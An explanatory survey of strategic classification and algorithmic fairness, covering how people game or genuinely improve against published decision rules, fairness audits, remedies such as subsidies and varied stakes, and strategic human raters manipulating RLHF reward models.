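An institution publishes a rule f, which accepts a person with features x if f(x) = 1 and rejects them if f(x) = 0. Anyone who has seen the rule can change x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′). If acceptance is worth 1, they choose the x′ that maximizes f(x′) − c(x, x′). People who already pass change nothing. People who can pass at a cost of at most 1 make the lowest-cost change that gets them accepted, and everyone else stays as they are. This is a Stackelberg game with the institution as leader.

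In the basic model, people adapt only by gaming the rule, so their true quality and the base rates stay the same. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) points out that equal error rates and predictive parity therefore still conflict after people adapt. Changes that make people better qualified call for different remedies.

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 1, and those who would score at least 0.5 without gaming are qualified, meaning they would repay. If a loan is worth 1 to each applicant and raising a score by a full point costs 5, applicants will raise their scores by up to 0.2 to get a loan. A cutoff of 0.5 then accepts everyone who started at 0.3 or above. If the lender moves the cutoff to 0.7, only people who started at 0.5 or above will reach it. The lender then accepts all the qualified applicants and no one else, although many of the scores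 it sees are inflated.

### When one group pays more to adapt

This solution fails when raising a score costs one group more than the other. Suppose raising a score by one point costs 5 for group A and 10 for group B, so A applicants can gain up to 0.2 and B applicants only 0.1. The groups are the same size, and each group's original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Cutoff | Lowest starting score that gets in, group A | Lowest starting score that gets in, group B | Mistakes |
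|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Admits unqualified A applicants who start between 0.4 and 0.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Admits some unqualified A applicants and excludes some qualified B applicants |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Excludes qualified B applicants who start between 0.5 and 0.6 |

Each of the three cutoffs misclassifies 5% of applicants, so a lender that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer one to another. It could avoid every mistake by using 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, but the law often forbids decisions based on group membership.

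Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* that, whatever weight the institution gives to each kind of error, its best single cutoff wrongly accepts people only from the group with lower costs and wrongly rejects people only from the group with higher costs. In the example, lowering the cutoff below 0.6 would only let in more unqualified people, and raising it above 0.7 would only exclude more qualified ones, so the best cutoff lies between 0.6 and 0.7. The result also holds for rules that combine several features, provided that costs rise linearly.

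The cutoff the institution picks within that range can depend on how the cost of each additional point changes. Hu and colleagues show this for evenly spread scores, equal penalties for both errors, and costs in B that are a fixed multiple of those in A. In that case, the institution picks the cutoff that is exact for B if each additional point costs less than the last, and the one that is exact for A if each costs more.

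"Cost" here covers more than money. Coaching for a university entrance exam also takes time and knowledge of what is on offer, and the same fee is a greater sacrifice for a poor family. The theorem requires group A to have costs at least as low as group B's for every feature. It also requires that anyone who would count as qualified in A would count as qualified in B with the same features. If A applicants can raise test scores more easily but B applicants can collect references more easily, the theorem does not determine which group bears the errors.

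### Why a subsidy can hurt the people it is meant to help

Since unequal costs cause the errors, subsidizing group B can remove them, but it can also leave applicants in both groups worse off. Suppose the lender uses a cutoff of 0.6 and then offers to cover half of B's costs. B applicants now pay 5 per point, the same as A applicants, so the lender can raise the cutoff to 0.7 and judge both groups without error. But a qualified B applicant who starts at 0.55 used to pay 0.5 to get in and now pays 0.75, and one who starts at 0.65 used to pay nothing and now pays 0.25. In group A, the unqualified applicants who used to get in no longer do, and many qualified ones pay more. The lender gains, but no applicant in either group is better off.

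Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the institution chooses the subsidy and cutoff that suit it best. In one of their examples, the institution sets the cutoff at 0.398 when there is no subsidy and judges everyone in group B correctly. Its best plan with a subsidy covers about 44% of B's costs and raises the cutoff to 0.546. The higher cutoff excludes qualified B applicants who start between 0.3 and 0.348. Someone who starts at 0.35 still gets in, but the amount they pay themselves rises from about 0.47 to 0.99.

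Subsidies don't always do this. If the lender had already been using a cutoff of 0.7, the same subsidy would have let in the qualified B applicants the lender was excluding, without making group A worse off. The harm comes from raising the cutoff, and Hu and colleagues suggest that an institution can avoid it by classifying people as it did before the subsidy. An assessor who hears that a lender helps disadvantaged applicants should therefore ask whether the lender also changed its cutoff.

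They also show that the institution and both groups can all prefer that nobody be able to change their features. In the running example, everyone would do at least as well under a cutoff of 0.5 with no gaming as under a cutoff of 0.7 with gaming. Making a feature harder for everyone to alter may therefore be better than helping more people alter it.

### The burden on qualified people

Error rates do not show what people spend to get the right decision. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this with the *social burden*, the average over qualified people of the lowest cost at which each could get accepted:

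B₊(f) = E[min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1 | y = 1],

where y = 1 means that the person is qualified. The burden is zero for someone who already passes. For someone who would have to spend 2 and therefore gives up, it is 2.

| Cutoff | Applicants misjudged | Burden on A | Burden on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Milli and colleagues prove that an institution must increase the social burden to be more accurate than it would be with the cutoff that ignores gaming. In the example, moving from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts errors by two thirds but places some burden on qualified applicants. Moving on to 0.7 quadruples that burden without making the lender more accurate. The burden is therefore a reason to prefer 0.6 that accuracy alone does not provide.

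The difference in burden between the groups grows too. If adapting costs B κ times as much as it costs A, and qualified people in both groups have the same features, the difference equals (κ − 1) times A's burden. Under a mild condition on how costs rise, the difference also grows when costs are equal but qualified people in one group tend to have lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers had lower scores than white borrowers, so raising the cutoff widened the difference in burden at every cost per point tested. Milli and colleagues assumed these costs rather than measuring them.

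Groups can bear different burdens even when their approval rates are equal. On the original scores, a cutoff of 0.6 approves 40% of each group, yet B's burden is twice A's. Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, prove that a rule with equal selection rates can still place a larger burden on a disadvantaged group. They add a limit on this difference to the training objective, and in tests on credit and income data, this limit lowered the minority group's burden. Equalizing burdens is a separate aim from equalizing errors. With cutoffs of 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, the lender would make no mistakes, but the burden would be 0.20 on A and 0.10 on B.

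### Why a Nash equilibrium can be gentler

The cutoff can be lower in a Nash equilibrium than in a Stackelberg equilibrium, because in a Nash equilibrium the institution only has to choose the best cutoff given the changes people have already made.

For group A alone, the Stackelberg cutoff is 0.7, at which the lender makes no mistakes. At a cutoff of 0.6, everyone who starts between 0.4 and 0.6 raises their score to exactly 0.6. Half of these people are qualified, but because they all have the same score, the lender can only accept or reject them together. Rejecting them would cause as many mistakes as accepting them, so a cutoff of 0.6 is also a Nash equilibrium, as is every cutoff between 0.6 and 0.7. The burden at 0.6 is a quarter of the burden at 0.7, but the lender accepts unqualified people who make up 10% of the group.

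Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, the Nash cutoffs form a range with the Stackelberg cutoff at the top. The Stackelberg equilibrium burdens people more than any other Nash equilibrium. Milli and colleagues don't think either extreme suits every case. An agency distributing disaster aid should not make people in need spend heavily to prove their need, but it wastes scarce supplies if it ignores gaming altogether.

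### Fair on the old data, unfair on the new

*Unfairness Despite Awareness* (Estornell, Das and colleagues, 2021) shows that a fair rule can become unfair even when everyone has the same ability to adapt. It compares the most accurate cutoff with one that gives up some accuracy to treat the groups more equally.

Suppose the difference between two groups' approval rates peaks at 20 percentage points when the cutoff is 0.5, and falls by one point for every 0.01 the cutoff moves in either direction, until it reaches zero. The most accurate cutoff is 0.6, where the difference is 10 points. To equalize approval rates, a lender raises the cutoff to 0.7. Then everyone learns to raise their score by up to 0.2, which has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by 0.2 on the original scores. The 0.6 cutoff would now act like 0.4, where the difference is still 10 points, but the lender's 0.7 cutoff acts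 like 0.5, where the difference is 20 points.

This *fairness reversal* happens because the lender reached equality by rejecting members of the advantaged group who had only just passed, and these are the people who can most easily adapt to pass again. Estornell and colleagues prove, for rules with a single score and under mild conditions on the data, that the fair rule becomes less fair than the accurate one for some range of adaptation budgets if and only if the fair rule's cutoff is higher. Reversals were common in their experiments on several standard datasets, including with rules that use many features. An assessor can check for this risk before anyone adapts by asking whether the institution achieved fairness by accepting more people or by rejecting more.

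*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) compared intended and realised error rates. It simulated lending to Black, Hispanic, white and Asian applicants, using American credit score data in which the groups' repayment rates ranged from 34% to 80%. Applicants in every group could game their scores at a cost of 0.2 or really improve at a cost of 0.3. One simulated lender ignored these responses and set a separate cutoff for each group, so that the same share of qualified people in each would get a loan. The cutoffs met this standard on the original data, but after people responded, the shares differed between groups.

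A second lender anticipated the responses and met the standard on the new data, but improvement was easy and very effective in this experiment. Almost everyone became qualified and got a loan, and nearly all of the few who remained unqualified got one too. The researchers chose how easy improvement was and how much it helped, drawing loosely on published reports about credit building. The experiment therefore shows that an audit of old data can give the wrong answer, but not how often real audits do. The comparison between the first lender's two sets of error rates is more useful, because any lender that later learns who repaid can make a similar one.

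### Similar people and random cutoffs

Group averages can also hide unequal treatment of people who are nearly the same. *Individual fairness* requires similar people to receive similar treatment. In *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, Zuo and Khalili (2026) take this to mean that the difference between two people's chances of acceptance must be at most M times the distance between their features, for some fixed M. They apply the same test to what people spend on adapting.

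Every fixed cutoff that turns some people away fails both tests. With a cutoff of 0.7, an A applicant who starts at 0.50 pays 1 and gets the loan, while one who starts at 0.49 pays nothing and does not get it. However large M is, some pair of A applicants, one starting just below 0.50 and the other at or above it, are close enough together to break the limit.

Zuo and Khalili therefore draw the cutoff at random. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, the applicant who starts at 0.50 has a 50% chance of being able to reach it, and the one who starts at 0.49 has a 45% chance. However, the lender then misjudges 5% of group A on average, whereas a fixed cutoff of 0.7 would misjudge nobody. To minimise these errors, Zuo and Khalili divide the possible cutoffs into narrow bands and use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose each band's probability.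 They also limit the probability of any small range of cutoffs, which ensures individual fairness.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between their two datasets. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which reflects both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections and has a maximum of 1. On credit scores, the largest difference in treatment per unit of distance fell from 4.42 to 0.10, while F1 fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. On law school records, used to predict who would pass the bar exam, the largest difference fell from 3.16 to 0.56, but F1 fell from 0.680 to 0.587. Among students who passed, the gap between racial groups in the share the rule accepted also rose, from 35 to 43 percentage points, so a rule that meets a standard of individual fairness still needs to be checked for differences between groups. A stricter cap reduced the gap to 31 points and lowered F1 to 0.545.

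In this model, people respond to the cutoff after the lender draws it. Suppose the lender instead draws a random cutoff between 0.35 and 0.65 for each applicant after they apply. Raising a score by 0.01 then adds at most 3.3 percentage points to the chance of acceptance, worth 0.033, but costs an A applicant 0.05 and a B applicant 0.10. Nobody games the score, so nobody bears a cost, and the lender misjudges 7.5% of each group in the same way. However, two identical applicants can get different answers by luck, which many people would not accept in a loan decision.

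### When people do not respond as the model assumes

All these results depend on assumptions about what people know and do. Hu and colleagues assume that everyone's costs are common knowledge. If a point costs group B 20 but the lender believes it costs 10, B applicants can raise their scores by only 0.05. The cutoff of 0.6, which was meant to accept exactly the qualified members of B, then excludes 10% of them. The lender can't detect this mistake from the scores of the people it accepted.

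Exact best response is also a strong assumption, and Milli and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. Suppose only half of the people who would gain from adapting do so. A cutoff of 0.7 then excludes 20% of qualified people in A and 30% in B. Group B still does worse, but the lender now wrongly rejects people in both groups, contrary to the theorem. Milli and colleagues prefer social burden to measures of what people gain, partly because social burden doesn't depend on how people actually respond. They also note that people learn to game a system gradually, as when self-published romance authors traded tips about Amazon's book recommendations in private chat groups. An institution could therefore start near the cutoff it would use if nobody gamed the system, then raise it slowly.

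People also copy each other. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants who imitate similar people whom the institution has already accepted. Each person's response then depends on whom they can see, so a forecast is wrong if it uses a single estimate of how hard it is for each group to change and treats everyone as independent. A group with few accepted members may have few examples to copy, even if the changes are easy to make.

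Finally, the standard model assumes that people know the rule, including any fairness constraint in it. In *Partial Fairness Awareness*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find that if the institution publishes its constraint, advantaged people can exploit it and cause a fairness reversal. If it hides the constraint, their model predicts that fewer qualified people get in and that both groups spend more on adapting, because people adapt to the wrong rule. They propose publishing a list of possible constraints without revealing which one applies, so that people can work it out from repeated decisions. In their experiments, this reduced differences between groups and let in more qualified people, compared with either alternative. The approach might suit a platform that judges a user's posts every day, but mortgage applicants rarely apply often enough to learn the constraint this way.

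### The order of an audit

These results suggest an audit in four steps, here applied to the lender with a cutoff of 0.6.

1. Measure fairness on data from before anyone could respond to the rule. The lender would approve 40% of each group, including 80% of the qualified and none of the unqualified. It passes demographic parity, equal error rates and predictive parity.
2. Model the response of each group. This requires estimates of what a change costs, how many people know the rule and how many of them act on it. Since these are uncertain, the auditor should use a range for each and check them against a small deployment. Here, the model is that A applicants gain up to 0.2 and B applicants up to 0.1.
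3. Measure fairness again, with the same definitions, after people have responded. The lender now approves 60% of A and 50% of B. It accepts every qualified applicant, but also 20% of the unqualified people in A and none of those in B. About 83% of approved A applicants repay, compared with 100% in B. The rule now fails all three tests. The auditor needs repayment records for this step, because the scores themselves are inflated.
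4. Compare the costs that qualified people in each group bear. The burden is 0.05 on A and 0.10 on B.

In the last step, records of what people spent can understate a group's burden when some of its members give up. At a cutoff of 0.7, qualified A applicants spend 0.20 on average and qualified B applicants spend 0.10, partly because half of the qualified B applicants who fall short of the cutoff give up and spend nothing. Counting what they would have needed to spend, B's burden is 0.40. An auditor should also survey qualified people who were put off from applying, since they appear in none of the lender's records.

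## Choosing a remedy when people's behaviour can really change

The right remedy for an unfair rule depends on whether people can become better qualified or can only look better. If they can only look better, the institution has to work with the existing base rates. If they can become better qualified, it can also try to equalise the groups' base rates, which removes some conflicts between fairness tests.

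### Telling improvement from gaming

Suppose a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) explain in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that the applicants have improved if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers simply tend to contribute more, the extra work doesn't make anyone more skilled. The company may not be able to tell which is true from its old records, because skill and contributions are correlated in both cases.

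They define the improvement that a rule f brings about as

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y],

where Y is the quality that the rule tries to predict. A rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive, and otherwise they say it encourages gaming. They prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which.

An assessor needs to know how much effort or money each kind of change takes, as well as what it causes. Using only features that cause the quality being assessed is therefore not a complete answer. An exam mark doesn't make anyone more skilled, but a rule based on marks still produces skill if studying is the easiest way to raise them, and cheating if buying the answers is easier.

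Only improvement moves the base rate. In the model of Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, a group with base rate p ends up with a base rate of

p + (1 − p)q,

where q is the share of its unqualified members who choose to improve. If p is 0.2 and q is 0.375, the new base rate is 0.5. People who game the rule do not enter the formula, however many they are. Those just below the cutoff tend to choose gaming even when improvement raises scores more, because a small, cheap boost will probably get them over. The share of people whose scores went up is therefore a poor estimate of q.

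*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) treats improvement as a matter of degree. It assumes that people who raise their features become as likely to be qualified as those who had such features all along. With a single score, the most accurate cutoff then lies between the one that ignores adaptation and the one that treats all adaptation as gaming. But the assumption fails if open-source work signals skill without building it, so an institution needs evidence that the assumption holds before using it to justify a lower cutoff.

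### Why different base rates force a choice

Four quantities describe how a yes-or-no rule treats a group:

- p, the base rate;
- TPR, the *true positive rate*, the share of qualified people whom the rule approves;
- FPR, the *false positive rate*, the share of unqualified people whom the rule approves;
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, the share of approved people who are qualified.

In these terms, equal error rates requires equal TPR and FPR, and predictive parity requires equal PPV. Qualified people whom the rule approves make up p × TPR of the group, and unqualified people whom it approves make up (1 − p) × FPR. PPV is the first of these amounts divided by their sum, which rearranges to

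FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

Once p, PPV and TPR are fixed, FPR is fixed too. Suppose PPV and TPR are both 0.8 in two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and approved | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and approved | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

An unqualified person is four times as likely to get approval in the first group as in the second. The institution could instead hold TPR at 0.8 and FPR at 0.2 in both groups, but PPV in the second group would then fall to 0.5. It faces this choice under any rule that approves some qualified and some unqualified people.

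Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Here a "positive" is a high-risk label, so a false positive can bring a harsher penalty. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that the label met predictive parity. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, if PPV and TPR are equal across the two groups, the identity makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

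Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express a probability. They require the scores to be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 have the predicted property. They also require the average score among people who have the property to be the same in both groups, and the same for people who lack it.

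Call these two averages a and b. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate p, so pa + (1 − p)b = p, or (1 − p)b = p(1 − a). If two groups have different base rates, the same a and b can satisfy this for both only when a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

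When a tool predicts future arrest, heavier policing of one group can raise that group's recorded base rate even if the groups behave the same way. The remedy is then to change the policing or the records.

### Matching behaviour by changing the stakes

Perfect prediction is rarely possible, so the practical way to avoid the fairness impossibility result is to equalize base rates. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty show how an institution could do this by changing the *stakes*, the rewards or penalties attached to a decision.

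Suppose an employer pays a bonus to staff whom it judges to have learned a new skill. The cost of learning, in time and effort, varies from person to person and is negative for those who would enjoy it. Costs follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of $1,000 and an average of $0 in group X and $1,000 in group Y. The employer's test is also more accurate for X, where 90% of skilled and 10% of unskilled people pass, compared with 80% and 20% in Y.

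In the first stage, the employer equalises error rates by adding randomness to decisions based on the more accurate test. It gives the bonus to 87.5% of people in X who pass and 12.5% of those who fail. Skilled people in X then get it 0.9 × 87.5% + 0.1 × 12.5% = 80% of the time, and unskilled people 20% of the time, the same rates as in Y.

In the second stage, the employer adjusts the bonus r. Learning the skill raises a person's chance of a bonus from FPR to TPR, so people learn if their cost is at most

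r × (TPR − FPR).

With a bonus of $1,667, people learn the skill if their cost is at most $1,000. That includes about 84% of X but only 50% of Y. The test now has equal error rates, but about 95% of bonus recipients in X are skilled, compared with 80% in Y. If the employer raises Y's bonus to $3,333, people in Y learn if their cost is at most $2,000, which includes about 84% of them. Base rates, error rates and PPV are then the same in both groups.

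Penn and Patty prove that this is always possible in their model, however much the groups differ in costs or in the accuracy of the test. But someone in Y now gets twice the bonus of someone in X with the same result. The employer has also deliberately made its test worse for X, so some skilled people in X miss a bonus they would otherwise have received. Penn and Patty offer the construction as proof of what is possible and do not recommend it for any particular use.

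The design requires the employer to know how costs vary within each group. It works only where people can still change the behaviour, which rules out cases such as a past crime. The model also assumes that people can influence the test only by learning the skill. If staff can buy the answers, a larger bonus also makes cheating more attractive, and the earlier results on gaming apply.

### When one reward can work for both groups

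Penn and Patty add two criteria about the incentives themselves. *Equal stakes* requires the same decision to have the same consequences in every group. *Aligned incentives* requires that the rule not reduce good behaviour in any group below its level without the rule.

Whether all four criteria can hold together depends on the spread of costs. The table adapts the paper's three examples to the bonus, using the error rates above.

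| Costs in X: average, standard deviation | Costs in Y: average, standard deviation | Would learn with no bonus (X, Y) | Bonus (X, Y) | Learn with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $1,000 | $1,000, $1,000 | 50%, 16% | $1,667, $3,333 | 84% of each |
| $0, $2,000 | $1,000, $1,000 | 50%, 16% | $3,333, $3,333 | 84% of each |
| $0, $2,000 | −$1,000, $1,000 | 50%, 84% | −$3,333, −$3,333 | 16% of each |

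In the top row, costs are higher throughout Y, so any equal bonus leaves fewer people in Y with the skill. The employer must give up equal stakes to satisfy the other three criteria.

In the middle row, X has more people for whom learning is very hard, so a large enough bonus lets Y catch up, and all four criteria hold.

The bottom row shows equality through levelling down. The only equal stake at which both groups learn at the same rate is a $3,333 fine for anyone judged to have the skill, which violates aligned incentives. An employer would do better to use unequal stakes here, paying $3,333 in group X and nothing in group Y, so that 84% of each group learn.

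All four criteria can hold exactly when there is some level, zero or higher, such that the same share of each group has costs at or below it. Small changes in the costs usually leave such a level nearby, so the condition doesn't depend on coincidence. But an employer that misjudges the costs may set the bonus at the wrong level and leave a gap.

### Changing which skills the rule rewards

*Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (Somerstep, Ritov and Sun, 2024) relies on the population changing over time. New workers enter a labour market, decide how much to train based on the hiring rule, and gradually replace those who retire. The employer chooses a rule for the workforce that this turnover will eventually produce. Pay is the same for both groups, whereas Penn and Patty treat the groups' costs as lasting and vary the reward between them.

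If one group starts with less skill or pays more to train, the employer has to use different hiring cutoffs to make the groups equally productive, but equal error rates require the same cutoff for both.

With several skills, the employer can adjust more weights in the hiring formula. Suppose training costs one group twice as much. In the model, effort on a skill is proportional to its weight divided by the cost of training it, so doubling that group's weights on trainable skills equalises effort. This alone would disturb the error rates, but the employer can correct them by changing the weights on skills that nobody can train, because those weights do not affect effort. Somerstep and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist under simplifying assumptions, including that only one kind of disadvantage is present. In a simulation with both kinds, their method achieved close to, but not full,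 equality on new workers.

They describe this as reform without unequal treatment, meaning equal error rates and equal PPV. The formula still differs by group, so a man and a woman with the same interview results could get different hiring decisions. The employer must also know the long-term effect of its rule, and the model leaves out what happens to workers before the population settles.

*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) instead examines which kinds of effort a rule rewards and for whom. An outside body, such as a regulator, specifies which features it wants people to improve, and the institution limits the difference between the groups' effort on those features. Everyone faces the same scoring formula, but people learn about it from others in their own group, so people in different groups may understand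 it differently.

Limiting the difference in effort between groups can reduce the behaviour a regulator wants to encourage. Suppose there is one desirable feature, and effort equals its weight divided by a group's cost, which is 1 in group A and 2 in group B. A weight of 0.6 produces effort of 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B. If the institution allows a difference of only 0.1, it must cut the weight to 0.2, which makes the rule fairer by this measure but lowers effort to 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B. With several features, the institution may be able to shift weight to ones that both groups can improve at similar cost.

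In experiments on American census data, Efthymiou and colleagues treated education, occupation and type of employer as the desirable features. The limit reduced accuracy most when the groups differed in education, and accuracy recovered slowly as they relaxed it. When the groups differed by age or country, accuracy recovered much faster. An institution can therefore expect to lose the most accuracy from this remedy where the disadvantage lies in a feature it wants people to improve. They also consider a one-sided limit, which stops a rule from rewarding the privileged group's effort more but allows the reverse.

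### Weighing the remedies

| Remedy | What speaks for it | Main objection | What the institution must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep base rates as they are and choose which fairness test to meet | Works even if nobody can improve | Another reasonable test fails | Which errors do more harm, and to whom |
| Make improvement cheaper, for instance with free courses | Decisions and stakes can stay the same for everyone | Slow, and can backfire if the institution then raises its cutoff | Whether courses raise the quality or only the score |
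| Vary the stakes by group | Can match behaviour even where one group's costs are higher throughout | Identical decisions have unequal consequences | Each group's costs and its response to larger rewards |
| Vary the weights on skills by group | Pay stays equal | Identical applicants can get different decisions | Which skills people can train, and the long-term response |
| Limit the difference in rewarded effort | One formula for everyone | May discourage useful effort | How effort on each feature affects the quality |

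Another common remedy is to lower the cutoff for the disadvantaged group. This gets more of its members approved today, but Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that it can reduce the group's incentive to become qualified, even when the groups face the same costs and differ only because of past disadvantage. In their simulation, described earlier, the lender that anticipated people's responses avoided this problem.

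The law may rule out some of these options. According to lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University, US law generally prohibits discrimination in areas such as employment, housing, lending and education on grounds including race, sex, religion and age. Stakes or weights that depend on one of these traits could lead to a claim of *disparate treatment*, which means treating people differently because of their group. A uniform rule may still have a *disparate impact*, which means harming one group more. Under *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which Penn and Patty cite, a formally neutral rule with this effect needs justification.

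They point to means-tested benefits and fines scaled to income as precedents for unequal stakes. Varying these by income is easier to defend than varying them by race or sex. An employer could similarly pay larger bonuses to people who face greater obstacles, such as caring duties or a long journey to the training centre. The groups' base rates might then match only roughly, but people with the same obstacles would get the same bonus.

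Some writers defend explicit group preferences as reparation. Somerstep and colleagues discuss a proposal that technology firms equalise the numbers of men and women even if this means discriminating against men, because past injustice kept women out. The argument is stronger for a firm that caused the disadvantage than for a new one. In either case, the preference disadvantages individual applicants who may have had no part in the injustice.

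### Finding out whether people are improving

Accuracy is a misleading sign of improvement. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) uses the example of a school that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out and gives them extra help. Predictions that keep coming true may mean the help is useless, because if it worked, the pupils would graduate and the predictions would look wrong.

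Kim and Perdomo distinguish forecasting an outcome from steering people towards a better one. They prove that an institution with data from randomly assigned decisions can learn one predictor that supports good decisions under many goals, including these two. They assume that a decision doesn't change a person's features, so their framework can be used to measure what extra help does for a pupil but not how people respond to a published rule.

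To estimate how a change in behaviour affects the outcome, the institution has to vary the rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (Horowitz and Rosenfeld, 2023) describes earlier methods that either experiment with the rule over time or use published rules as *instruments*, meaning things that change people's behaviour but affect the outcome in no other way. If a new hiring rule leads applicants to train for ten more hours on average, and their later output rises by 5%, each hour adds about 0.5%. The estimate is wrong if the new rule also attracted more capable applicants.

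A lender could test this more directly by telling one randomly chosen set of future applicants about a new rule and leaving another set under the old one. After both have had time to respond, it lends on the same terms to 1,000 people picked at random from each set, whatever their scores. Suppose 500 repay under the old rule and 560 under the new one. The gain is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 10.4. If the higher scores had predicted a gain of 15 points, most of the rise in scores did not reflect better repayment.

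The lender needs these figures for each group separately. If the groups are the same size, an overall gain of 6 points could be a gain of 12 points in the group with lower costs and none in the other, which would widen the gap between their base rates.

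## Learning preferences from people who want to sway the model

People who rate a model's answers during training can influence the rule it learns, while loan applicants adapt to a rule that already exists. AI companies depend on these ratings because nobody can write down everything that makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

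The usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has three steps.

1. Raters see a question x with two answers and choose the better one.
2. Engineers fit a *reward model* r, which gives every answer a score. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means an 88% chance.
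3. Engineers train the assistant's policy to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that training a reward model on conflicting ratings treats them as noisy readings of one shared opinion. That is reasonable when raters are checking arithmetic. But if they disagree about how cautious an assistant should be with medical questions, the reward model has to combine their preferences, and a rater who understands how it does so can try to shift the result.

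### Averages reward exaggeration

Suppose five raters choose how cautious an assistant should be on a scale from 0 to 20, and the assistant is set to the average of their reports. Their ideal settings are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If all of them report honestly, the average is 4. If the last rater reports 16 instead of 6, the average becomes 6, which is the setting that rater wants.

The median, or middle report, stays at 4. The last rater can't improve on this, because reports above 4 don't change the median and reports below 4 can only lower it.

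When reports are averaged and everyone exaggerates, the result depends on where the scale ends, so whoever sets the scale partly decides the outcome. On a scale from 0 to 20, in one Nash equilibrium the first three raters report 0, the fourth reports 5 and the fifth reports 20, for an average of 5. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first three report 0 and the other two report 10, for an average of 4.

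RLHF raters submit comparisons rather than numbers, but they can exaggerate in much the same way. In the model of Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each of k raters compares n pairs of answers. Rater i values an answer by adding up d known features, such as length and politeness, with personal weights θ_i. J_i(π) is the average value that rater i gets from policy π. An honest rater produces data D_i by choosing according to θ_i, and a strategic rater produces data D̃_i by choosing as someone with different weights would. A training method π(·) is *strategyproof* if, for every rater i, every false set of weights and any data D₋ᵢ from the others,

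E[J_i(π(D_i, D₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[J_i(π(D̃_i, D₋ᵢ))].

It is ε-strategyproof if lying never gains a rater more than ε.

Methods that estimate each rater's weights and maximise the total value across raters fail this test. In one of the paper's examples, answer A has ½ of each of two features, and answer B has ¾ of the first and none of the second. Rater 1 cares only about the first feature and rater 2 only about the second, with a weight of 1 each. A is worth 1 in total and B is worth ¾, so the method chooses A. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, the reported total for A falls to ½, below B's ¾, and the method chooses B. Rater 1 then gets ¾ instead of ½, and rater 2 gets nothing.

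Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can cut the group's welfare from nearly the maximum to almost zero, however many honest raters there are. The strategic rater claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about, so no honest rating offsets the claim. This works only if there is an unwanted answer with a lot of that feature, and the theorem doesn't establish how often raters would find one.

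### What voting theory rules out

The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, from the 1970s, applies to voting rules without randomness when at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order. The only strategyproof rule under these conditions is a dictatorship, in which the same voter always decides the outcome.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to calculate how much total value a strategyproof rule can lose. Suppose each of k raters gets 1 from their favourite answer, almost 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. Rater 1 ranks A first and B second, and everyone else ranks B first and A last. A rule that makes rater 1 the dictator picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth almost k. With five raters, the group gets about a fifth of what it could have had.

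They prove that without further assumptions, every strategyproof method has worst-case welfare of at most 1/k of the best possible. More comparisons do not help. Randomness does not help either, because a strategyproof random rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules that only choose between two fixed options.

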